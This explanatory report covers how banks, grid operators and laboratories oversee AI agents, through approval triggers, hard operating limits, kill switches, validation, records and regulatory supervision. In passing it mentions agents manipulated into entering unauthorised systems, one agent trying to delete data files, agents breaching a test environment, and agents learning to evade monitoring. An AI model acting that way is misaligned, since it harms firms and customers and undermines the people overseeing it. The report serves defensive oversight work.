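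CNA reports that the FSB's final, non-binding guidance asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and to oversee higher-risk uses more intensively. The June draft gave the example of a bank that might require approval from one or two people for transactions above a certain value. Some decisions, such as whether to pay a medical insurance claim, may still need approval every time, and agents may need to be banned from making others.

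The final version also dropped the draft's suggestion that firms adapt their personnel procedures and treat agents as "synthetic employees". It warns instead that agents don't reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. This is a sensible change, because a manager who asks an agent to reduce the number of overdue invoices can't assume, as she usually could with an employee, that it won't delete them. DIGIT describes one insurer's tests in which people manipulated agents into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files.

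An agent can also change more abruptly than an employee. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a warning in the guidance that an agent's capabilities can change when it gets new tools or prompts. If a bank sets its triggers for an agent that can only draft refunds and later lets the agent send them, the old triggers may no longer cover the main risk. It would make sense to review the triggers whenever an agent's permissions change.

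Industrial firms are more cautious. Timo Lindfors of Advania, an IT company, told the Finnish electronics magazine ETN that he knew of no industrial network in Finland where AI makes changes without human approval. These networks connect the machines in factories and similar sites, where a bad change can halt production or endanger people. At some sites, a second expert must check even changes proposed by humans. Lindfors wants the same check for AI's changes, and a plan prepared in advance for undoing each one. He knows his own market best and may have missed some sites. He expects firms to give AI more freedom as it proves itself on tasks whose consequences they can contain.

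Grid operators take a similar approach to new AI tools, which mostly advise their staff. India's renewable energy minister, Pralhad Joshi, has said that human oversight must remain central to critical grid operations, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt looking at AI to improve grid management, enable predictive maintenance*. This is a political statement that leaves open whether a person should approve each action. No grid requires such approval for its older automation, because devices such as relays would be useless if they had to wait for it.

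These views conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different amounts of work. If a control room handles 30 requests a day to disconnect equipment and a proper check takes ten minutes, checking every request takes five hours, a small burden compared with a blackout. At ten minutes each, the bank's 10,000 small actions would take almost 1,700 hours to check. The right form of oversight depends mainly on how many actions there are, how quickly they take effect and whether anyone can undo them.

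| Work | Time to intervene | Oversight that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Slices of a large share order; protective relays | Less than a second | Limits set in advance, automatic stops and later review |
| Blocking card payments | Seconds | Random checks, and a quick way for customers to object |
| Payments by a bank's agents | Minutes or hours, if the bank holds them | Approval above risk-based triggers, plus random checks |
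| Cooling a data centre | Minutes | Supervision, with staff able to take over |
| Disconnecting a power line for repair | Minutes to days | Approval of every action |
| Experiments in a self-driving laboratory | Hours or days | Approval of each round and of any dangerous material |

Breeden's view suits the first three rows, and the FSB's triggers are most useful in the third. The industrial view suits planned work on the grid, where actions are few and mistakes are expensive. It would suit data-centre cooling poorly, because staff there usually have time to correct a temperature drift without approving each new setting.

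In research, people can approve the plan for a round of experiments instead of each experiment. In the protein project that used GPT-5, checking each of the 29,527 mixtures for two minutes would have taken 984 hours. The work came in six rounds, so scientists could have spent a whole day reviewing each plan in a small fraction of that time. They would have had to look for danger as well as scientific merit, because the screening program didn't check for danger. Reviewing plans would also use human judgment where King thinks it is still better than AI's, in identifying which questions are important.

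### Using AI to watch AI

Banks may not have enough people even for a mix of triggered and random checks. In its June draft, the FSB expected that as the number of agents grows, firms will need AI systems to monitor them and alert people to possible problems, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. Some securities regulators are already experimenting with AI that assesses other AI. Under the draft, firms and individuals remain ultimately accountable, even where machines do most of the monitoring.

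A monitor can read every action, a task that 42 people can barely manage. It could also keep up with an agent that strays from the firm's intentions before staff can notice or react, a danger Reuters reported from the same draft. But language models tend to make similar mistakes, so a monitor built on one may miss the errors an agent is most likely to make. A firm can reduce this risk by using a different kind of check where one exists, such as a simple rule that compares each payment with the customer's written instructions.

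People who depend on alerts also need to know that the alerts are working. On 14 August 2003, the alarm software failed at FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio. For more than an hour, the operators didn't realise that they had stopped receiving alarms, while several of the company's power lines failed. The blackout that followed affected about 50 million people. A bank that relies on an AI monitor could detect a similar failure by planting a bad action every morning and checking that someone gets the alert.

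## Limits that do not depend on the AI

An operating limit is a bound on a system's actions that separate hardware or software enforces, whatever the AI requests. It works without anyone having to respond, whereas an alert protects a bank or a grid only if somebody responds in time.

This kind of limit is older than AI agents, and it works on human controllers too. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a tight turn over Arizona, and the F-16 went into a dive. An instructor in another aircraft radioed the student three times to recover. At about the third call, a separate system calculated that the jet was about to hit the ground, rolled its wings level and pulled it up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the case to introduce a general design. One part of the controller, which may be a person,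 a neural network or anything else, issues requests aimed at performance. A second part checks each request and changes or refuses it if it would be unsafe.

### The nearest permitted action

The second part can carry out the permitted action that is closest to the request. To find it, the program has to

minimise ‖u − r‖²

subject to bᵢ(x, u) ≥ 0 for every constraint i

Here r is the AI's request, u is the action the equipment carries out, x is the current state of the system, and bᵢ is negative if the action would break constraint i.

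Suppose an AI requests 8 MW from a battery that can safely deliver or absorb at most 5 MW. The program chooses the output u that minimises (u − 8)² subject to −5 ≤ u ≤ 5, where negative values mean absorbing power. The allowed value closest to 8 is 5, so the battery delivers 5 MW. A request for 3 MW would go through unchanged.

The limits can also change. If only 2 MWh rem
 above the battery's reserve and the instruction lasts half an hour, the battery can deliver at most 4 MW. *Reference-Free Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Grid-Friendly Tie-Line Power Shaping* (2026) calculates the limits for a factory's energy storage this way from its power rating, stored energy, losses and the length of the instruction.

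The formula is more useful when constraints involve several devices. If two batteries share a cable that can carry 7 MW and the AI commands 5 MW from one and 4 MW from the other, the nearest permitted outputs are 4 MW and 3 MW.

A limit has to act before the danger point. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't hit the wall yet but can't brake in time. Suppose a data centre's computers must stay below 30°C, the room can warm by half a degree a minute and the backup chillers take five minutes to start. The limit then has to start the chillers at 27.5°C.

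In fallback control, a simpler controller or a human procedure takes over completely, as in the F-16's roll-and-pull manoeuvre. This is easier to understand than continuous correction but more abrupt.

Both designs suit firms that update their AI often, because the limit doesn't become harder to verify as the AI becomes more complicated, and engineers don't have to verify it again when the model changes. However, the AI must not be able to change the limit, so the limit should run on separate equipment with passwords the AI doesn't have. AI agents breached their test environment in July 2026, so nobody can assume that containment will hold.

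A limit also depends on its measurements. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that controls machines, lists fresh estimates of the system's state among the requirements, along with a feasible alternative action and a fallback in case the calculation fails. In the earlier example of the two power lines, a limit that used the same two-hour-old readings as the AI tool would have allowed the same mistake.

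Even a perfect limit covers only harms that someone has written down as constraints. A battery can sell 5 MW at the worst hour of the day, and a lender's model can refuse the wrong applicants, without breaking any constraint.

### Simulated batteries and grids

*Cost-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking and Projection for Battery Energy Storage* (Chen, Kuo and Ou, 2026) tested two layers of limits on a simulated 2.5 MW battery that traded at New York prices from 2020. An AI trained by reinforcement learning chose a power level each hour. One layer removed impossible choices before the AI chose, and the other corrected any bad choice afterwards.

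With both layers on, the battery broke none of the limits the researchers recorded. When they switched off the first layer, about a third of the AI's requests during a period of unusually flat prices were infeasible, and the second layer corrected them all. When they switched off both, the battery changed its power too quickly about 23 times per 6,720 hourly decisions. The AI had evidently not learned the limits itself. Removing the limits did not raise its profit in this test. Chen and colleagues stress that a clean record in simulation does not formally guarantee that the battery will stay within its limits.

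On a transmission grid, one bad action can overload a line and set off further failures. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026), a separate program simulated the result of each action the AI proposed. If a line would overload, the program looked for a safe action that changed as few of the AI's settings as possible.

In normal conditions, the AI kept a small simulated grid running for an average of 164 out of a possible 200 steps, and 188 with the safety program. When the safety program filtered random actions instead, the grid lasted only 102 steps, because blocking bad actions doesn't supply a good plan. Malik describes the limits as hard guarantees, but an average of 188 means that some runs still failed early. A program that checks only one step ahead can let a grid drift into a state where no safe action remains.

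### Price checks, kill functions and circuit breakers

Financial firms place a pre-trade check between a trading program and the exchange to compare each order with preset limits. The program selling the pension fund's million shares normally sends orders of about 300 shares at around $50, so the firm might refuse any order for more than 10,000 shares or at a price more than 5% away from the latest one.

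If the program tried to sell 300,000 shares at once, the check would refuse the order rather than trim it to 10,000. A request that far out of range suggests something is wrong with the program, in which case selling 10,000 shares would also be a mistake. Substituting the nearest permitted action is better suited to equipment such as batteries, where a request for 8 MW may simply be too high.

In the United States, these checks are compulsory under the Market Access Rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), brokers with access to an exchange must have controls reasonably designed to block erroneous and duplicate orders, and orders that would exceed preset credit or capital thresholds. The chief executive must certify the controls every year.

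The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), the EU's technical standard for algorithmic trading, applies whether or not a program uses AI. It requires limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages a firm sends. Firms must also have a "kill functionality" that lets them immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every trading venue. According to ESMA, the EU's securities markets regulator, a single decision should be enough to withdraw all of these orders, with gradual procedures to limit market disorder.

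Exchanges operate circuit breakers, which pause trading for everyone. American exchanges halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. If it falls 20%, they close for the day. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* requires trading venues in the EU to have mechanisms to manage volatility and arrangements for suspending a member's access.

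### Relays, fallback control and laboratory interlocks

In a power system, a protective relay has its own sensors and its own connection to a circuit breaker, so it disconnects a damaged line whatever the control-room software recommends. But engineers can choose a bad setting for the relay. In the blackout of August 2003, some relays disconnected lines that were heavily loaded but undamaged, which pushed more power onto other lines and spread the failure. American reliability standards now require settings that leave operators time to relieve an overloaded line.

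Fallback control can take over before anything breaks. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) proposes a way to do this in local electricity networks. A program scores how uncertain the AI's model is about each situation, and if the score is too high, a conventional optimisation program chooses the action instead. Engineers set the threshold using past cases. If they had 200 critical cases and accepted missing 5% of them, they would choose a threshold that hands at least 190 to the fallback. The method doesn't guarantee the same detection rate in conditions unlike those past cases.

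Laboratories use interlocks, which prevent two conditions from occurring together. Hobbs and colleagues mention lifts that can't move while their doors are open. American rules for cabinet X-ray machines require two interlocks on each door, one of which must physically cut power to the X-ray generator when the door opens. An AI agent could choose the sample and the exposure time, but it couldn't turn on the beam while the door was open.

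A laboratory's suppliers provide another limit. Many companies that make DNA to order compare each sequence with lists of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and also check the customer. If a sequence matches, the order goes to a specialist, who may ask what the DNA is for. This screening protects against dangerous designs from people or AI, and the laboratory's software can't switch it off. It would have been useful in the GPT-5 protein project, which had no automatic check for danger.

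DNA screening is still largely voluntary. In 2024 the US government announced that federally funded researchers would have to buy from suppliers that screen, but a presidential order in May 2025 called for the policy to be revised. The law is stricter for some chemicals. For example, EU sellers of ingredients for explosives must report suspicious transactions to the authorities within 24 hours. These checks depend on lists, so they are weakest against dangers that have not yet been listed.

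### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The best-known case for limits on automated trading involved ordinary software. Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. Its SMARS program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges.

SMARS contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test Power Peg again.

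Starting on 27 July 2012, Knight installed new code on the servers that ran SMARS. The code reused a setting that had once activated Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

On 1 August, from about 8:01 a.m., Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth activated Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter, so it kept sending orders after it had bought or sold everything the customers wanted.

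Senior staff soon saw a large position growing in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could stop orders. Its monitoring screen didn't display the limits or issue automatic alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

While SMARS was still trading, the technology team tried to repair it by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers. This activated Power Peg on those servers too.

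In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders and more than 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 companies. Knight was left with unwanted holdings of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of 74 others that it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. Other investors also paid or received the wrong prices. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

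A simple limit would have prevented most of this. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2 million a second. An automatic stop at $2 million, or a program that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it, would have cut off the server long before anyone understood the fault.

The Market Access Rule already required such controls, and Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm satisfied it. Their review mostly confirmed that existing controls worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS failed. Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 when a trading desk accidentally used test data in the live market, and it fixed only that problem. In 2013 Knight agreed to pay $12 million, without admitting or denying the findings, in the first case the SEC brought under the rule. Knight's failure is strong evidence that limits should be connected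 directly to the flow of orders, and it also shows that legally requiring limits isn't enough.

### A stop for the whole market

Limits at each firm would have contained the failure at Knight, because only one firm was at fault. But they wouldn't stop ten firms from selling on the same signal if each stayed within its own limits. In her June 2026 speech, Breeden therefore raised the possibility of "circuit breakers or kill switches" that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

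Breeden presented this as a question for research, alongside whether markets that use AI agents are resilient enough and whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals. The Bank of England's simulated markets could help answer it. She proposed no specific rules, according to The Next Web's *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026).

A rule that stopped only AI traders could make a crash worse. Suppose investors want to sell a million shares and buy 800,000, and AI systems account for 400,000 of the sales and 500,000 of the purchases. Without the AI systems, 600,000 shares would be for sale and buyers would want only 300,000, so the number of shares for sale per share wanted would rise from 1.25 to 2. The rule would also need a way to identify AI orders. EU law already requires firms to flag orders from algorithms, but the flag doesn't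 distinguish algorithms that learn from those that follow fixed rules.

It would be equally hard to trigger the stop only when faulty AI was the cause. After the Flash Crash, regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation. In practice the trigger would have to be something visible at once, such as the price or the number of orders, and the stop would have to apply to everyone.

That is close to the circuit breaker American share markets already have. A new stop would add more in Europe, where exchanges mostly pause one share at a time, and in bonds and currencies, which trade largely outside exchanges. It would also be hardest to build in those markets, because no single operator can halt all the trading. Breeden's idea is therefore worth studying more as a way to fill gaps between existing stops than as a special switch for AI.

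### When stopping causes harm

Stopping a trading agent can leave a firm with a half-finished transaction. Suppose the agent sells $100 million of shares and is about to buy futures contracts to offset the sale. The kill function cancels the purchase, prices rise by 2%, and the firm loses $2 million on a risk it had planned to avoid. Firms can reduce this danger by letting a person or a simpler program place orders that shrink existing positions, while blocking all other orders. They have to weigh any remaining loss against the cost of leaving a faulty program running, which for Knight was far greater.

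A power grid has to keep running when an AI that controls part of it fails. If a battery is delivering 100 MW, switching it off removes that power at once. The solution is to disconnect the AI and keep the equipment running. The battery could hold its last safe output and then reduce it by 10 MW a minute, which gives other plants ten minutes to respond. But if one software fault hit 50 such batteries, the grid would still lose 5,000 MW over those ten minutes. Grid operators therefore need to know what the fallbacks are and how many devices use each one.

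Traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it begins. In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. On 7 January the market fell 5% soon after opening, and when trading resumed, the fall reached 7% within minutes. Regulators suspended the system that evening, after four days of trading.

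The two thresholds were close together, so investors who missed the first chance to sell had good reason to sell quickly. American thresholds are further apart. They triggered four halts in March 2020, and a review by exchanges and other firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. However, some of the reviewers ran the system they were judging, and AI agents may behave differently from frightened investors in a pandemic. A learning agent might discover that selling after a 6% fall is profitable when the market is likely to reach a halt at 7%. Regulators could test for this in simulated markets before they set thresholds for agents.

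Finally, somebody has to decide when to restart. If a safety program hands control back as soon as the danger passes, the AI may immediately repeat its request, and control can switch back and forth. Hobbs and colleagues describe instead keeping the backup in charge until the system meets a separate release condition. An exchange can restart trading after a fixed time, because the pause lets people find information and place new orders. A faulty trading program needs a different condition, because a 15-minute pause won't repair it.

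The person who approves a restart should not be under pressure to resume too early. In a trading firm, that person should be someone outside the desk that is losing money. In a self-driving laboratory, a scientist could inspect the last round of samples before approving the restart.

Frequent false alarms create pressure to remove the limit. During research on the F-16's safety system, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. Its designers therefore ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. They also let pilots switch the system off, which helped win the pilots' trust. A bank or utility may not want to give an AI's operators the same freedom, but it should expect them to look for a way around any limit that keeps stopping good work.

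## Testing, records and supervision by regulators

An operating limit blocks only the dangers that someone has thought of. Tests can reveal others before a firm lets a system act, and records can later show what the system did and who could have stopped it. Firms can do most of this testing and record-keeping for their own systems, but finding the dangers that arise between firms requires someone who can observe many of them at once, usually a regulator.

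### Independent validation in banks

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another US bank regulator, issued guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7. They expected banks to have each model checked by people who had neither built it nor depended on it. Those people needed the knowledge to find faults, a reason to look for them and enough influence to get them fixed.

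Suppose a lender wants to use a new credit model. The validators examine its design, including whether the past applicants in its data resemble future ones, and compare it with a simpler model. Once the lender is using it, they compare its predictions with the results. If the model gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 5% chance of default, about 50 should default, with a standard deviation of about 7. If 80 default, chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But a recession can cause many defaults at once, so the validators still have to work out whether the extra defaults reflect a flaw in the model or a change in the economy. The defaults may also take a year or more to happen.

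An accurate model can still treat people unfairly. In its *Response to Consultation*, Better Markets, a US group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, cites a student-loan lender that paid $2.5 million in July 2025 to settle with the Massachusetts attorney general. The lender's model used the default rates of applicants' colleges, which counted against graduates of historically Black colleges even if their own credit was strong. A validator who checked only how well the model predicted defaults might have approved the use of those rates.

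US regulators revised the guidance in April 2026, as SR 26-2. According to Better Markets, the revised version excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance may therefore cover a conventional credit model but not an agent that sends refunds. Banks still have a general duty to manage the agent's risks, and they can voluntarily apply the guidance's methods to it.

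An agent is harder to validate than a credit model because it chooses from a huge range of actions, often with no single right answer. Reed and colleagues suggest that an agent should pass if it performs at least as well as a human would in the same situation, as judged by people from the same field. This standard is workable for one firm but less adequate for an agent that 50 firms use, because all 50 copies may make the same mistake, whereas the mistakes of 50 clerks differ.

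Rare failures are easy to miss. If an agent fails with probability p on each task, the chance that n independent tests all miss the fault is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a bank's AI agent fails once in 10,000 tasks, 1,000 tests will miss the fault 90% of the time. The bank would need about 30,000 tests to reduce that to 5%. If 1,000 tests produce no failures, the bank can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. If its agents take 10,000 actions a day, they could still fail almost 30 times a day.

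These figures are reliable only if the tests resemble real conditions. Hall points out that Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that almost collapsed in 1998, calculated its risks from data that didn't go back to volatile periods such as 1987. Running more tests on the same calm years wouldn't have made up for the missing data.

### Testing trading agents together

Validating a trading agent in isolation also does not show how it will interact with other agents. In his 2024 speech, Hall proposed testing such agents in "multi-agent sandbox environments", simulated markets where several agents trade with one another.

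A simplified example shows what this could reveal. Suppose bad news lowers a share price by s. Each of n agents responds to any fall by selling enough to cause a further fall a times as large. The agents then respond to that further fall too, and so on. If na is less than 1, the total fall is

s + s·na + s·(na)² + … = s/(1 − na)

Let s be 2% and a be 0.08. The price falls by 2.2% with one agent in the market, 10% with ten, and 50% with twelve. Real buyers would probably step in long before the price fell by 50%, but a firm that tested its agent alone would see only the harmless-looking 2.2% fall and have no warning of the larger ones.

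Hall also wanted tests that search for an agent's weak points. Neural networks don't always respond smoothly, so a tiny change in prices might switch an agent from buying to selling. Testers can use a program to search for such changes instead of relying on a few past crises. They should also look for signs that the agent gains from making a shock worse, and check that it follows the rules for their own sake, not just to avoid getting caught. One cautious alternative is to use deep learning to find trading signals and then put those signals into simpler, more predictable programs. Hall understood that some firms were already doing this.

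A simulated market contains only the rivals and crises its designers can model. Firms keep their trading agents secret, so each has to test its own against imitations of the others. A regulator could ask for copies of the real agents and run them together, but the trading secrets it held would attract thieves. Even that test would cover only the agents in use at the time. Hall wanted testing to continue after deployment because an agent can forget parts of its training or change its behaviour in response to other agents.

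### Testing on a copy of the grid

Engineers can test a control-room tool on a digital twin, a simulated copy of a grid. The New York Power Authority, a state-owned utility, has expanded a laboratory that uses digital twins to test how new technologies would affect the grid, according to RTO Insider's *New York Department of Public Service (NY DPS)* (2026). The announcement doesn't mention AI, but the method is also suitable for testing AI tools.

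A utility might first give the AI tool live readings without connecting it to any controls, and compare its recommendations with what the operators did. This shows where they differed, but not which decision was right. To test a recommendation, engineers can carry it out on a simulated copy of the grid, make a line fail and check whether customers still have power.

Engineers can't simulate every combination of failures in a large power grid. A network with 10,000 lines, transformers and power plants has 10,000 possible single failures, about 50 million pairs and about 167 billion sets of three. If each simulation takes a second and the utility has 1,000 processors, testing the single failures takes ten seconds and the pairs 14 hours, but the sets of three take more than five years. Large blackouts often involve several failures, so engineers have to choose which combinations to test and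 may leave out one that could cause a blackout.

The copy of the grid may also lack some of the equipment. A copy without the data centres' rule of switching to backup power after three voltage dips couldn't have predicted the sudden loss of 1,500 MW of demand in Virginia in 2024. The copy also becomes less accurate as new data centres and batteries connect, unless someone updates it.

### When the system changes after approval

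Another weakness of all these tests is that the system may change after it passes. If a bank needs six weeks to validate a model and the supplier updates it every four, the bank can never finish validating one version before the next arrives. Reed and colleagues also describe "runtime behavioural drift", in which an agent's behaviour shifts as it accumulates interactions, even without an update.

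A bank can ask its supplier to keep the old version of a system available while it tests the new one. It can also rerun a fixed set of tests after each update, which is quick but finds only the kinds of fault that the tests cover. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), which represents large financial firms, wants suppliers to disclose material changes promptly. Better Markets would require a new assessment whenever a system does something outside its documented scope. The two proposals complement each other, because a supplier can announce an update but may not notice that one customer's agent has started acting outside its documented scope.

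### What a usable record contains

When an agent causes harm, investigators need to know what information it acted on and what it was allowed to do. For example, the savings agent described earlier might mistake a temporary interest rate for a permanent one and move £8,000 to another bank. The table shows what a useful record of that transfer might contain.

| Entry | Example | What it helps to establish |
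|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The web page the agent read at 9:02, offering "4.9% for three months" | Whether the page was unclear or the agent misread it |
| Version | The model's name and release, its instructions and its settings | Whether an update introduced the fault |
| Action and result | £8,000 requested at 9:03 and sent at 9:33 | What the bank has to put right |
| Permission | The customer's standing consent, with a £2,000 minimum balance | Whether the agent exceeded its authority |
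| Chance to intervene | An alert to the duty clerk at 9:04 | Whether anyone had the time and power to stop it |

Commercial services update their models, so a model's name alone may not identify the version someone used. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) proposes that scientists report in their papers the model's exact version, the date they accessed it, its instructions and its sampling settings, which control how random its answers are. Even with these details, the same input can produce a different answer, so the record has to include the agent's original output in case investigators cannot recreate it.

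*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) says it should always be clear which human or AI scientist took each action and why. The reason is the hardest part to record, and investigators should check the agent's account of it against its inputs and actions.

Records also help people other than investigators. Reed and colleagues quote the Mills Review as saying that one customer's record can settle a complaint and that many records together can show the regulator a pattern.

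### What utilities could reconstruct

In October 2026 an expert told Wilden, who was reporting on AI in the electricity industry, that most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why". This is one person's judgement, but it is plausible because utilities designed their record-keeping for people and older software.

An article in Utility Dive, a trade publication, gives a cybersecurity example in which a monitoring system flags 10,000 events a day and an AI tool reduces them to 500 alerts for staff. According to the article, most utilities couldn't tell an auditor why the tool dismissed the other 9,500. At 10 kilobytes an event, evidence on the dismissed events would take up only 95 megabytes a day. It is harder to decide in advance what to store, and to have someone check a sample of the dismissals for mistakes before an attack exposes one.

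On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered the state's utilities to report on their use of AI twice a year, starting within 60 days, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026). The review covers how they use AI and which types, such as machine learning or generative AI. The commission's chairman acknowledged that some uses may benefit customers, and the commission will use the reports to decide what further rules it needs.

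Walton calls this an audit and notes that it covers gas and water as well as electricity. WXXI News describes something closer to an inventory, since the utilities report on themselves. That is a sensible start, but an inventory can't show whether any of the systems acted correctly. To check that, the commission would need to pick some AI decisions and ask the utility to reconstruct them, which would also test the expert's claim.

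Connecticut's attorney general and a ratepayer advocate have asked regulators for a similar review of whether AI helps to manage electric, gas and water systems (Keller, 2026, *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use*). Their petition asks for details of each system, including the level of human oversight, and for information about outside suppliers, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026).

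### The responsibility map

A record can show that nobody stopped an action, but by then it is too late to decide whose job that was. King proposes settling this for AI scientists before anyone deploys them. His responsibility map names the people who

- authorise each class of experiment
- monitor the system
- can suspend it
- verify its results
- investigate failures
- report incidents
- are accountable for the whole.

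Filling in the map can expose gaps. The A-Lab, for example, had someone on call for mechanical faults, but the main dispute was over how its software had read X-ray patterns. With a map, the team would have had to put someone's name beside "verify its results" before announcing any new materials. The map can also reveal a conflict of interest, such as when the scientist who authorised an experiment would also investigate its failure.

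British financial firms already keep a similar map of senior managers' duties. Better Markets wants a named senior person to answer for every high-risk use of AI in finance, even if nobody can explain a particular decision, and would not let a firm pass that duty to a supplier. Naming someone helps only if that person has the access and time to do the job. For example, a laboratory that runs all night needs someone who can suspend it during the night.

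### Registers, exercises and incident reports

Even good tests and records at every firm don't show what the firms have in common. A regulator can fill part of this gap by combining many firms' registers of AI use, which list each system and its purpose.

Suppose a regulator finds that banks buy their AI from five suppliers with 20% of the market each. A standard measure of diversity is

N = 1/Σsᵢ²

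Here sᵢ is the share of supplier i, and N is the number of equal-sized suppliers that would give the same concentration. With five equal shares, N is 5. But if four of the suppliers build their products on the same underlying model, that model has 80% of the market and N falls to about 1.5. This shows up in the register only if it lists the underlying model as well as the supplier. The register will also leave out tools that staff use without permission and AI built into ordinary software, so Better Markets wants firms to keep searching for unlisted systems.

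A sector-wide stress exercise can test what happens when many firms respond to the same shock. In a Bank of England exercise completed in 2024, about 50 firms described how they would react to a severe fall in markets. The Bank worked out how those reactions would interact and asked the firms to respond again. Managers can say how their traders would react, but they may not be able to predict what an AI agent would do. Firms would have to run the agent itself through the scenario, several times if its responses vary. Reed and colleagues report that British MPs on the Treasury Committee recommended AI-specific stress tests by the end of 2026.

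Incident reports can reveal faults that no exercise included. If a fault affects each bank once in ten years, a single bank may dismiss it as a one-off, but a regulator that receives reports from 50 banks will see about five a year. GFMA wants clearer categories for AI incidents such as prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in text that an AI reads, and data poisoning, where someone corrupts the data that a model learns from. It suggests building on FIRE, a standard reporting format that the FSB published in 2025, so that a bank doesn't have to report one event in several ways.

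Reed and colleagues are less hopeful about learning from incidents, because an agent's decisions vary so much that one failure may be little help in predicting the next. This objection is weaker when reports include the agent's inputs and version, not only the harm, because regulators can then at least try to reproduce the failure at other firms.

### Suppliers that many firms depend on

Suppliers hold much of the information that firms need for their reports. GFMA argues that financial firms often lack the bargaining power to demand it and may be unable to switch to another model quickly. Large suppliers also offer their own logging and safety controls, which may not work with other suppliers' controls. A bank with three suppliers could therefore need three monitoring systems and find it hard to trace a transaction that passed through all three suppliers.

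GFMA suggests standard documents that describe a model's data, tests and limitations. It also wants authorities to treat dependence on a few AI suppliers as a risk to the whole system instead of leaving each firm to manage it. A bank can keep a backup model but can't control whether other banks choose the same one.

Governments have begun to supervise such suppliers directly. Reed and colleagues expected the British authorities to designate major AI providers as critical third parties by the end of 2026, and the EU has a comparable regime under its Digital Operational Resilience Act. Reed and colleagues think perhaps only the major AI companies have the expertise to interpret what suppliers disclose, so regulators might require those companies to analyse the risks to the system. The best-informed people would then be judging their own products, so independent specialists would have to check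 their work.

### Watching systems while they run

Most regulators review a firm's conduct after the event, using information that the firm supplies. Reed and colleagues argue that this won't control the risks of autonomous AI, because the reviewers learn too little and too late. They propose continuous supervision, in which reviewers would have real-time access to logs, test results and system documents, clear routes for raising problems, and possibly the authority to suspend the AI. Supervisory AI systems would do most of the monitoring, because people couldn't read all this material. The Mills Review has recommended that the FCA develop a system of this kind.

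The case for live reporting to regulators is strongest when the danger isn't visible at any single firm. If customers' AI agents start moving deposits, each bank sees only its own withdrawals. A regulator with live totals from every bank could see within a minute that the money was all going the same way, while a quarterly report would show this only weeks after the run.

The case for regulators checking individual actions is weaker. If the agents at each of 50 banks took a total of 10,000 actions a day, the regulator would receive 500,000 records a day. A monitor that wrongly flagged 0.1% of them would raise 500 false alarms a day. The banks know their customers better and should do this checking, while the regulator looks for patterns across banks.

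Continuous supervision also brings new risks. Reed and colleagues warn that agents may learn to get around monitoring if it interferes with their goals. A regulator that could suspend any bank's AI would be an attractive target for hackers. After an accident, a firm might argue that the regulator had been watching and raised no objection. Before regulators accept such a role, the law would have to make clear that access to the logs doesn't amount to approval.

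### The dispute over voluntary practices

The FSB's guidance on AI, which includes the approval triggers described earlier, is voluntary. Its June 2026 draft offered twelve "sound practices" from which firms could choose. In their responses to the draft, critics and the industry each described what they thought was missing.

Better Markets found the draft comprehensive for a single firm but poorly suited to risks that arise between firms. It wanted the FSB to state that practices at each firm are necessary but not sufficient, and to commit to monitoring shared models, data and suppliers across the sector. It also warned that a menu of practices could validate "whatever an institution was already doing", since the firms choosing from it profit from moving quickly. It asked for a strong presumption against full autonomy for agents that handle customers' money, so that a bank would have to justify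 granting it.

One of Better Markets' main examples is the October 2025 crash in cryptocurrency prices, which led to about $19.3 billion of forced sales. Better Markets blames algorithms selling at the same time. Cryptocurrency exchanges automatically sell customers' holdings when their losses grow too large for their collateral, which requires only a fixed rule. The crash is good evidence that automated selling can spread, but it doesn't show that AI makes this worse.

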